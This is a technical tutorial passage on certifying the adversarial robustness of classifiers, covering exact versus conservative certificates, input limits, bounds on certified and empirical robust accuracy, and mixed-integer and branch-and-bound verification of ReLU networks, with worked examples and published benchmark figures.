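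The class with weights (2.9, 0) scores 2.9, only 0.1 behind class 1, and becomes the new runner-up. But its boundary with class 1 is at distance 1, because the two scores change by almost the same amount when the input changes. The nearest rival is therefore not always the runner-up, so the formula must include every class. Neither conservative method accounts for this shared movement, so their radii shrink sharply. The class with weights (−100, 0) scores −100 and poses no threat to the prediction either, but it raises K from 4 to about 100 and greatly shrinks the radius of the certificate that depends on K.

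Subtracting the weights of class 1 from those of every class can make the separate bounds exact. In the original example, this leaves every prediction unchanged and gives the weights (0, 0), (−3, 4) and (−4, 0). Class 1 now always scores zero, so its sensitivity is zero, and the separate bounds give 2/5 = 0.4 for class 2 and 4/4 = 1 for class 3. It is therefore better to bound the score differences than the scores.

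### When only some inputs are possible

All the distances so far assume that an attacker can submit any list of numbers, but many inputs have limits. Pixel values, for example, often range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the nearest boundary point lies outside the permitted range, the attacker cannot use it.

At the input (0.1, 0.9), the earlier two-class classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 has a score of 1.9, and the formula gives 1.9/5 = 0.38. The nearest boundary point, (−0.128, 0.596), has a negative first coordinate. If inputs must stay in [0, 1]², the attacker can reduce x₁ by at most 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.3. The remaining 1.6 must come from reducing x₂ by 0.4. The nearest permitted boundary point is therefore (0, 0.5), at distance √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.412.

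At radius 0.4 the formula does not certify robustness, although no permitted input in the ball changes the class. Its condition is now sufficient but not necessary. It remains sufficient because excluding inputs that are not permitted from the ball cannot create an adversarial example.

Moving the forbidden point (−0.128, 0.596) back to the edge of the square gives (0, 0.596), where the score is still 0.384 and the class is unchanged. The attacker has to make up for the blocked coordinate by moving the other one further. Hein and Andriushchenko solve this problem exactly for linear classifiers. Their solution has a single unknown, λ, and each coordinate moves by −λwᵢ but stops if it reaches its limit. As λ grows, x₁ reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.033, and x₂ keeps moving until the score reaches zero at λ = 0.1. With d coordinates, sorting the values of λ at which they reach their limits leads to the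 answer in time proportional to d log d, so computing the exact certificate within a box takes little more time than using the formula.

The effect of the limits depends on the norm.

| Norm | Formula at (0.1, 0.9) | Robust radius within [0, 1]² | A nearest permitted boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.475 | 0.475 | (0.1, 0.425) |
| ℓ2 | 0.38 | about 0.412 | (0, 0.5) |
| ℓ∞ | about 0.271 | 0.4 | (0, 0.5) |

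The ℓ1 attacker changes only x₂, which can change far enough without reaching its limit, so the formula stays exact. The ℓ∞ attacker would change both coordinates equally, so the limit on x₁ hinders it most. At the earlier input (0.5, 0.75), the limits have no effect in any of the three norms because the nearest boundary points all lie inside the square. One can therefore check an input by computing its nearest boundary point. If that point is a permitted input, the formula is exact for the original input.

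Sometimes no permitted input lies on the boundary. For example, the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 is positive everywhere in the square, so the prediction never changes and the robust radius is infinite. The formula nevertheless gives 1.1 at (0.5, 0.75).

Permitted inputs can also have gaps between them, as in a digital image whose pixels take only whole-number brightness values. If the input coordinates of the first classifier must be multiples of 0.25, the nearest permitted points to (0.5, 0.75) with a zero or negative score are (0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.5), both about 0.559 away. The formula gives 0.5, which is again sufficient but not necessary.

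With several classes, the exact radius within a box is the smallest of the box-restricted distances to the rival classes, but computing all of them is rarely necessary. Croce and colleagues first compute the unrestricted distances, which never exceed the restricted ones, and sort them. Starting from the smallest, they compute the restricted distances in turn and stop as soon as one is below the next unrestricted distance. In the three-class example, the point (0.76, 0.57) is inside the square, so the restricted distance to class 2 is 0.4. The unrestricted distance to class 3 is 1, so the search ends. When they applied the same restriction to their certificates for ReLU networks, the certified radii grew by 20% on average.

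A radius computed using the input limits is valid only if those limits hold in the deployed system. At (0.1, 0.9), the restricted test certifies radius 0.4. If the system accepts negative numbers, an attacker can submit (−0.14, 0.58). This point is at distance 0.4 and has a score of −0.1, so the certificate is false.

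## Claiming robustness from a certificate that is only sufficient

A claim that a classifier is robust at radius r requires only a sufficient certificate, and an exact one would not make the claim stronger. This matters for neural networks because, unlike linear classifiers, they have no short formula for the robust radius, and most tests that scale to large networks are conservative.

If a sufficient test certifies an input at radius r, then by the definition of sufficiency the classifier is robust at that input and radius. This conclusion does not require the test to be necessary as well.

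A sufficient test never certifies an input at which the classifier is not robust at radius r, however many robust inputs it also declines to certify. Necessity would only add that a decline shows the classifier is not robust at that input. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, observe that certification does not have to identify the inputs at which a network is not robust, and that this leads to efficient methods.

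A conservative certificate is as certain as an exact one. For the linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 at the input (0.5, 0.75), the exact formula and the conservative test that divides by ‖w‖₁ both certify radius 0.3, so both guarantee that no perturbation within that radius changes the predicted class.

### What the two errors cost

A false certificate leads people to rely on a prediction that an attacker can change. The test's output looks the same for false and correct certificates, so once somebody finds a false one, every other certificate from that test needs checking. When the test declines to certify a robust prediction, people can see that it declined. They then have to claim less, use more computing time or have a person look at the prediction, and a better test may certify it later.

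In the annual competition for verification tools, an incorrect result loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, according to the scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues report. If every error were found, a tool that guessed "robust" whenever it had no proof would gain points from guessing only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses were right.

If a car hands control back to the driver whenever the test declines to certify an input, frequent needless declines make the system useless. That is a good reason to look for a less conservative test, but it does not justify an unsound one, because its certificates would not support the claim of robustness.

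### Certified, refuted or undecided

For one input and one radius, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run a sufficient test. If it certifies, record "certified".
2. If it declines, run an attack. If the attack finds a point in the ball with a different class or a tie, record "refuted".
3. If the attack also fails, record "undecided".

In the one-dimensional example from the beginning, with the input at 1 and a robust radius of 2, the score-bound test certifies radius 1. At radius 1.5 the test does not certify the input and no attack can succeed, so the verdict is "undecided" even though the classifier is robust. At radius 2.5 an attack that searches to the right finds the input 3.5, which belongs to the other class, so the verdict is "refuted". An attack that searched only to the left would miss this point, and the verdict would be "undecided". That verdict would be less informative but still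 correct, because the procedure never treats a failed attack as a certificate.

The steps that take the least computation come first. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) starts with bounds that are quick to compute and an attack, then runs an exact solver for at most 600 seconds per image. More time or better tools can turn an undecided input into a certified or refuted one. Certified and refuted verdicts are final, provided the test is sound and the adversarial example is genuine.

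Anyone can check an adversarial example by measuring its distance from the input and running the classifier on it, but rounding can make the result uncertain close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues report that the organizers of the 2026 competition ran each submitted counterexample through a fixed reference program and required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output met its condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. A cautious evaluator would likewise record such an input as undecided.

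### Combining several radii

Different sufficient tests often give different radii for the same input. None of these radii exceeds the robust radius, so one may always report the largest. In the linear example, dividing by ‖w‖₁ gives 0.357, and bounding the two stages of the classifier separately gives 0.442, which is still below the robust radius of 0.5.

Running more than one test is worthwhile because the best test can vary from one classifier to another, as it did when the three-class linear example gained a fourth class. If the certificates hold only with high probability, as in randomized smoothing, their error bounds add. Combining two certificates that each fail with probability at most 0.1% gives one that fails with probability at most 0.2%.

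Attacks give upper bounds on the robust radius, and the nearest adversarial example found gives the tightest one. In the linear example, the DeepFool attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.51, and the certified radius is 0.442, so the robust radius lies between 0.442 and 0.51.

When the test's lower bound on the robust radius equals the attack's upper bound, the radius is known exactly. This happens here if a sound test certifies every radius below 0.5 and an attack finds the tie at (0.2, 0.35). The bounds can meet at a particular input even if neither the test nor the attack is exact in general.

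### From one input to a test set

Suppose that an evaluator applies the procedure to 1,000 test inputs at one radius, and that the classifier gets 900 of them right.

| Outcome | Inputs | Correct and robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 100 | No |
| Correct and certified | 620 | Yes |
| Correct and refuted | 180 | No |
| Correct and undecided | 100 | Unknown |

The robust accuracy is the share of inputs at which the classifier is both correct and robust. The 620 certified inputs count towards it, and the 280 misclassified or refuted inputs do not. The robust accuracy therefore lies between 62%, if none of the undecided inputs is robust, and 72%, if all of them are.

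The certified accuracy, 62%, is a lower bound on the robust accuracy, and only this share may be claimed as robust. The empirical robust accuracy, 72%, is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack. An evaluator who ran only the attack would have reported this figure, which is an upper bound. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack causes more misclassifications and so gives a tighter upper bound. A better certificate raises the lower bound.

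The midpoint, 67%, is not an estimate of the robust accuracy. The undecided inputs are the ones on which both methods failed, and nothing implies that half of them are robust.

The bracket from 62% to 72% applies to these 1,000 inputs. If they are a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive, the usual 95% margin of error for the 62% figure is about 3 percentage points either way. A claim about future inputs should allow for this margin.

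### Reading a published table

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both certified and empirical robust accuracy for BRONet-M, an image classifier. Most of the network's layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so a large gap between the top two scores certifies an image. Empirical accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network classifies 81.1% of the images correctly. The shares below of images that are certified and of images that survive the attack come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

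| ℓ2 radius | Certified | Survives AutoAttack | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2% | 18.5% |

At radius 108/255, the robust accuracy lies between 40.4% and 62.6%, so the table supports a claim of "at least 40.4%". The gap between these bounds widens with the radius, from 6.2 to 22.2 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, the bounds at the largest radius are 12.3% and 27.5%, so the true robust accuracy could be more than twice the certified figure.

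The paper reports that the empirical figure exceeds the certified one at every radius and cites this as evidence that the certificates are correct. Correct certificates imply this order, but it can also occur when some certificates are false. If the attack in the example with 1,000 inputs also succeeded on 20 of the 620 certified inputs, 700 inputs would survive, which is still more than 620 even though 20 certificates would be false. Comparing the results input by input would reveal the false certificates.

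The certified and empirical accuracies in a table do not always bracket the true robust accuracy, because they may refer to different perturbations. The same paper lists BRONet-L, a larger network, with a certified accuracy of 70.6% and an empirical accuracy of 68.8%. The certified figure can be higher because the certificate covers ℓ2 perturbations of norm 36/255, while the attack uses ℓ∞ perturbations of norm 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each of them by 2/255 produces an ℓ2 perturbation of norm about 111/255, far outside the certified ball.

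De Palma reports a certified accuracy of 32.6% alongside an empirical accuracy of 32.30% for one Tiny-ImageNet network. The certified figure covers only the first 500 test images, as noted in a footnote to the table, while the empirical figure covers the whole test set. The network's certified accuracy is 27.88% over the whole set.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy with an empirical figure that uses a different norm and a different denominator. The certified accuracy is a share of all inputs, while the empirical figure is a share of the correctly classified ones. In the example with 1,000 inputs, this would mean comparing 62% with 720/900, or 80%, instead of 720/1,000, or 72%, so a gap of 10 points would look like 18. The paper calls its table a consistency check, not a proof, but still attributes gaps of up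 to 30 points to a conservative statistical bound. Part of such a gap may come from the mismatched denominators.

### Is the certificate loose or the model fragile?

The best objection to conservative certificates is that their poor results are ambiguous. If a network that seems robust receives few certificates, Zhang writes, the cause may be "undue conservatism in the certificate, or an undiscovered vulnerability in the model". Lee and colleagues had earlier suggested that large networks may lack effective certificates either because the certificates are too loose or because robust networks of that size are hard to obtain. Leino found the same ambiguity in the results on CIFAR-10. The dataset's classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both correct and robust on every image at the usual radii, but the best deterministic ℓ2 methods had remained at about 60%.

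Mirman and colleagues give an example of a small robust network for which interval bounds, the simplest kind of score bound, give an output range from −1 to 1. The sign of the output determines the class, so this range does not prove that the network is robust. They also prove that training cannot always remove the problem. For a certain dataset of three points on a line, a network with one hidden layer can be completely robust, but interval bounds cannot prove complete robustness for any ReLU network.

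Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which interval bounds become looser without limit. A two-number state goes through the same linear update at every step, and an attacker may add an input of size up to ε at each step. The state never moves further than about 4.7ε from zero, but the interval bounds grow by a factor approaching 1.2 per step and exceed 22,000ε after 50 steps. A classifier that read this state could be very stable and still receive no certificate on a long input.

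The objection is correct, but it does not weaken a claim of robustness. It concerns what we can conclude when the test declines to certify an input, whereas the claim rests only on inputs that the test certified. If the certificate was loose, the claim is smaller than it could have been but still true.

An attack can also answer part of the objection. In the example with 1,000 inputs, 280 correctly classified inputs have no certificate. The attack shows that the classifier is fragile at 180 of them, so the cause is unknown only for the other 100. For BRONet-M on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeds on about 45% of the correctly classified but uncertified images at each of the three radii.

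The result is much clearer for the networks that De Palma trained with a method called CC-Dist at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. On average, they classify 55.18% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, 36.40% remain correctly classified under AutoAttack, and 35.05% receive a certificate. AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for over nine tenths of the correctly classified images that lack a certificate, so a tighter certificate could raise these networks' certified accuracy by at most 1.35 points.

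CC-Dist trains each network partly to imitate a "teacher", a network trained only to resist attacks. At radius 2/255, one teacher classifies 73.26% of the images correctly under AutoAttack but receives certificates for only 1.2% of the 500 images that De Palma tested. Its student classifies 70.71% correctly under AutoAttack and receives certificates for 64.4%. The teacher could be slightly more robust than the student or far less robust, and its low certified share does not show which. De Palma therefore writes that the students surpass their teachers in verifiability.

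Zhang also warns that training a network against an overly conservative certificate can make it too cautious, sacrificing performance for perceived safety. De Palma's student network classifies 81.55% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 88.23% for its teacher. Such a loss lowers the network's quality but does not invalidate its certificates.

### Claims that need more than sufficiency

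To claim that a classifier is not robust at an input, one needs an adversarial example or a tie within the radius. Failing the certificate's test is enough only if passing it is necessary for robustness. The claim that robust accuracy on a test set is at most 72% rests on the 280 inputs that were misclassified or shown not to be robust, and doesn't depend on the certificates.

Showing that a certified radius is the largest possible requires a tie between classes at exactly that distance, or adversarial examples at distances arbitrarily close to it. An exact solver can supply this evidence because it finds the nearest point where the class changes or ties.

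Comparing certified figures isn't enough to show that one model is more robust than another. Rewriting the scores of the one-dimensional classifier raised its certified radius without changing any prediction, so ranking by certified radius would have put one version above the other even though they are equally robust.

We can tell which of two models is more robust without an exact method if the certified accuracy of one exceeds the empirical robust accuracy of the other, at the same radius and norm and on the same inputs. Results quoted in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* meet this condition. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained with SABR has a certified accuracy of 35.3%, while BRONet-L has an empirical robust accuracy of only 21.0%. The SABR network is therefore more robust at that radius, although it classifies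 only 52.0% of the unperturbed images correctly, compared with 81.6% for BRONet-L.

More often the brackets overlap. At radius 2/255, De Palma compares CC-Dist with CC-IBP, the same training method without a teacher.

| Training method | Certified | Survives AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| CC-IBP | 63.51% | 69.03% |

CC-Dist is ahead in both columns, but its robust accuracy could still be lower than that of CC-IBP, for example 65% against 68%. The evidence supports the claim that CC-Dist has higher certified accuracy with this verifier and time limit. To show that it also has higher robust accuracy, one would have to settle enough of the undecided images that the brackets no longer overlap.

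A claim about a training method also has to allow for chance. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then ran a leading verifier on 100 images per network, for up to five minutes each. At ℓ∞ radius 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks, although the networks had almost identical ordinary accuracy. Le and Cao also list eleven papers that report gains in certified robustness of between 2.04 and 9.85 points without confidence intervals.

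A certificate for a particular trained network is valid whatever the seed, but this spread undermines any claim that a method is better because one network, perhaps with a lucky seed, did well. The size of the spread probably depends on the kind of training. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does not aim at certificates. De Palma trained six networks per method to be certifiable, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean certified accuracies at radius 2/255 extend only about a quarter of a point either way.

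### How to word the claim

A robustness claim should specify the network, the inputs, the norm, the radius and the method, including any time limit. The wordings below use the example with 1,000 inputs and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

| Evidence | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| One input has a certificate | "No ℓ2 perturbation of norm at most 0.5 changes this prediction." | "A perturbation of norm 0.51 changes this prediction." |
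| One input is undecided | "We could neither prove nor refute robustness at this input." | "This input is vulnerable", or "This input is robust, since all our attacks failed." |
| 620 inputs have certificates | "Robust accuracy on these 1,000 inputs is at least 62%." | "Robust accuracy is 62%", or "38% of the inputs are vulnerable." |
| 720 correct inputs survive the attack | "Robust accuracy is at most 72%." | "The network is robust on 72% of the inputs." |
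| Model A has more certificates than model B | "A has the higher certified accuracy under this method." | "A is more robust than B." |

Some claims go too far even when the certificate is exact. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, an essay on certificates and security, that a certificate does not show that a prediction is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. A certificate for changes bounded by a norm also usually does not cover other kinds of change, such as rotating an image.

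For example, if an attacker tampers with the one-dimensional classifier's input by moving it from 1 to 6, the class changes from A to B, and the score-bound test then certifies class B at radius 2. The certificate is correct because every input between 4 and 8 belongs to class B. But the attacker moved the input by 5, and the certificate doesn't cover changes of that size.

If the attacker can move an input by at most 2, the original input must lie within distance 2 of the one received, and the same certificate guarantees that the network assigns both to the same class. An operator can therefore claim that such an attacker did not change the prediction, without knowing whether an attack took place.

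A conservative test gives reliable information about robustness only when it issues a certificate. Cullen and colleagues argue the reverse, that the only reliable, actionable information from current certification techniques is the absence of a certificate. An operator may reasonably send every input without a certificate to a person for review, but the missing certificate is not evidence that the prediction is fragile or that anyone attacked the input.

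## Getting an exact certificate for a neural network

Around almost every input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier, and the distance formula for linear classifiers applies there. The formula changes between regions, so no single formula gives the network's robust radius, and an exact method has to account for every formula that applies somewhere in the perturbation ball.

### Where the linear formula stops

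Each neuron in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and a bias to get a number z, then outputs max(0, z). The neuron is active if z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Both outputs are linear in z, so once we know which neurons are active, the network is a single linear function of its input. A linear region is a set of inputs with the same pattern of active and inactive neurons.

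Let D be the distance from the input to the decision boundary according to the region's linear formula. Let E be the distance from the input to the region's edge, where the first neuron switches on or off. Inside the region, every z is a linear function of the input, so the same distance formula gives E.

- If D is at most E, the robust radius is exactly D. The nearest boundary point lies in the region, where the formula is valid, and no closer point changes the class.
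- If D is larger than E, then E is a sufficient radius, because the score keeps its sign all the way to the edge. Beyond the edge the network follows a different formula, so finding the robust radius means searching further regions.

Croce and colleagues certify ReLU networks with this rule and train them to have larger regions, which makes the rule certify larger radii.

### A network with two neurons

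Take the network

f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which assigns x to the positive class if f(x) > 0 and to the negative class if f(x) < 0. Its two neurons divide the plane into four regions.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for f(x) | Where the classes tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2 − 2x₂ | x₂ = 1, to the right of (1, 1) |
| Positive | Negative | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 2, up and to the left of (1, 1) |
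| Negative | Positive | 2 + x₁ − x₂ | Nowhere |
| Negative | Negative | 2 | Nowhere |

The decision boundary therefore has a corner at (1, 1), where its two straight parts meet.

At the input (2, 0) both neurons are active and the score is 2. The formula 2 − 2x₂ has weights of norm 2, so D = 1. The edges of the region are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂, both at distance 2/√2, or about 1.414. Since D is smaller than this distance, the robust radius is exactly 1, and the nearest boundary point is (2, 1).

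At (1, 0) the score and D are the same, but the edges are only 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 away, so the rule guarantees robustness only up to that distance. Across the line x₁ = x₂ the score becomes 2 − x₁ − x₂, and the distance formula for that expression also gives 0.707, with (1.5, 0.5) as the nearest zero. A zero of a region's formula is on the decision boundary only if it lies in that region. The point (1.5, 0.5) lies outside it, and the network's actual score there is 1.

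The robust radius at (1, 0) is 1. To prove it, suppose that f(x) ≤ 0. Then x₁ + x₂ must be positive, because otherwise f(x) is at least 2. Two cases remain:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then f(x) = 2 − 2x₂, so x₂ ≥ 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then f(x) = 2 − x₁ − x₂, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. Since x₂ is the larger of the two numbers, x₂ > 1.

In both cases the second coordinate has moved by at least 1, so x is at distance at least 1 from (1, 0). The point (1, 1) is at distance exactly 1 and has a score of 0, so no larger radius is possible.

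The input (0, 0) lies on the edges of all four regions, so E = 0 and the rule gives no guarantee. The same cases prove that the robust radius there is √2. If f(x) ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ ≥ 1, so x₁ ≥ 1 and the norm of x is at least √2. If f(x) ≤ 0 and x₁ < x₂, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, so the norm is at least the distance from the origin to the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, which is 2/√2 = √2. The point (1, 1) again attains the bound.

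### Encoding a ReLU with one binary variable

Four regions are easy to check by hand, but the number of regions grows quickly. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. The two-neuron network has d = 2, ℓ = 2 and n = 2, which gives 2² = 4. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and therefore too many regions to list.

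The alternative is to treat the pattern of active neurons as an unknown and let a solver look for it. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that throughout the ball a neuron's z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and its output y equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. Such neurons are stable and need no special treatment. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and four constraints:

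y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. So the constraints allow exactly the values that the neuron can produce.

Within a radius of 0.9 around (1, 0), both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 1 − 0.9√2 and 1 + 0.9√2. Rounding outwards gives l = −0.28 and u = 2.28. Since l < 0 < u, both neurons are unstable, and the program has two binary variables.

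The solver then searches the ball for an input with f(x) ≤ 0. The network is robust at that radius if the solver proves that no such input exists, and not robust if it finds one. The solver can also minimize the size of the perturbation subject to f(x) ≤ 0, which gives the robust radius directly. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms can be expressed with linear constraints, while the ℓ2 norm needs a quadratic expression. None of the three requires extra binary variables.

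The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, so loose bounds slow the search but cannot make the answer wrong. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average time per image on one network rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

### Branch and bound

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes much easier to solve, but it allows outputs that the neuron cannot produce. With the bounds above and z = 1, choosing a = 0.5 permits y = 1.14, although the true output is 1. The relaxed program therefore gives a conservative test. Branch and bound turns such a test into an exact one by splitting the problem wherever the test is inconclusive:

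1. Compute a lower bound on the score over the whole ball. If it is positive, certify.
2. If it is not, run the network at a promising point, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the score there is zero or negative, stop, because the network is not robust.
3. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and split the problem in two, one part with z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each part, so the bounds usually become tighter.
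4. Treat each part in the same way, and discard it once its lower bound is positive.
5. If no parts are left, certify.

For the two-neuron network at (1, 0) and radius 0.9, even very simple bounds are enough.

| Part of the ball | Lower bound on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 − 2.28 + 0 = −0.28 | Split on x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | Discard |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.28 | Split on x₁ − x₂ |
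| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2 − 2(0.9) = 0.2 | Discard |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | Discard |

The part with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 covers two regions, and one bound eliminates both. This helps much more in large networks, because discarding a part early removes every region inside it.

The last row depends on the condition that defines the part, x₁ ≤ x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.9 in the ball, the sum is at most 1.8. Without the condition, the sum could reach 2.28 and the bound would still be negative. α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, can use these conditions efficiently when it computes bounds.

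At radius 1.1, the bound for the part where both neurons are active is 2 − 2(1.1) = −0.2, at the point (1, 1.1). This point lies just outside that part but is still in the ball, and the network's score there is 2 − 2.1 = −0.1. It is therefore an adversarial example, and the search ends.

With k unstable neurons, repeated splitting produces at most 2ᵏ parts in which every neuron is fixed. The score is linear in each part, so a solver can find its exact minimum there. The method is therefore exact if it finishes.

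Some tools split the input space instead. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN divides a box of inputs into smaller boxes, which have tighter bounds, and processes tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. This works well when the network has few inputs. It can fail to finish if the lowest score is exactly zero, as it is at (1, 0) and radius 1. The lower bound on a box around (1, 1) is never positive, however small the box becomes, so the search ends only if it happens to evaluate (1, 1) itself.

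### A short refutation and a long proof

To refute robustness at radius 1.1, it is enough to compute the distance from (1, 0) to (1, 1.1) and run the network once, at (1, 1.1). The proof of robustness at radius 0.9 lists three discarded parts, shows why each has a positive score, and shows that together they cover the ball. If a part is missing, the proof does not establish robustness. With hundreds of unstable neurons, the list can contain millions of parts.

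The verification competition reflects this difference by requiring tools to supply their counterexamples but not yet their proofs of robustness. Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs as a longer-term goal.

When the time limit expires, some parts of the search are usually unresolved and may contain an adversarial example, so the exact method does not certify the input. It can therefore certify fewer inputs than a conservative method. On one small MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues reached their limit of 1,200 seconds on 372 images that an earlier conservative method had certified.

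Giving a verifier more time does not always help much. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN with three time limits in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*. The last column below gives the upper bound from attacks.

| Network | ReLUs | 10 s | 30 s | 2,000 s | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 33% | 35% | 40% | 90% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 41% | 43% | 44% | 94% |
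| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 34% | 40% | 42% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the smallest network, running the tool for 200 times as long raised the verified share by only 7 percentage points and left half the images undecided. Each additional neuron the tool has to split can double the number of parts it must process, while the number it can process grows only in proportion to the time. A full mixed-integer encoding with a limit of 10,000 seconds also verified 40% of the images.

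Liao and colleagues did better by giving up exactness. After a short run of α,β-CROWN, their method encodes only a few important neurons with binary variables and lets the variable a range between 0 and 1 for the others. Relaxing a neuron can only add possible outputs, so the test remains sufficient. On the six hard networks in the study, this reduced the undecided share from 20–58% to 8–15%. With a fixed time limit, a good conservative method can therefore certify more than an exact one.

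### The first exact robust accuracy on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. For each of the 10,000 test images, their solver found either a certificate or a perturbed version that the network misclassified. The images without a certificate, including those the network gets wrong without any perturbation, made up 4.38% of the test set, so the robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%.

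Before this, the best evidence gave only a range. A strong gradient attack had succeeded on 4.11% of the images, and the best conservative method had left 5.82% without a certificate. Exact certification revealed 27 vulnerable images that the attack had missed. The attack missed many more at larger radii. On a network trained for radius 0.4, it gave an error of 39.22%, while the exact figure was 48.98%.

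The computation took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, or about 10 hours for the test set on eight processors, which is surprisingly fast for a network with 4,804 ReLUs. On average, only 121 of them were unstable. These have 2¹²¹ possible patterns (about 2.7 × 10³⁶), but the solver explored an average of only 1.91 branches per image, and for most images the initial bounds were enough.

Other MNIST networks at the same radius show how much the number of unstable neurons matters. Here "undecided" is the gap between the proved upper and lower bounds on the error.

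| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained for certification | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | None |
| Same architecture, trained against attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.00% |
| Larger convolutional, trained for certification | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 0.01% |
| Fully connected, trained against attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | None |
| Fully connected, trained with a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.45% |

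A network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long to verify as one with 48,064, even though both had about 300 unstable neurons. The solver also saves time when it can prove early that no allowed perturbation leads to a particular rival class. It ruled out about seven rival classes per image on the larger convolutional network and none on the network with 500 ReLUs.

Training can make neurons stable, but this may reduce accuracy. Tjeng et al. and Liao et al. both tested a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs that is easy to verify but misclassifies about 73% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

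### What solvers could do in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition gives every tool the same problems and hardware of equal cost. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won. Its developers had added a method that removes already verified portions from the parts still to be checked. The method cut the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

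In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 problem sets. The main track contained 3,373 problems, some about image classifiers and others about aircraft controllers, power grids or databases. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

| Problem set | Size of network | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
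|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
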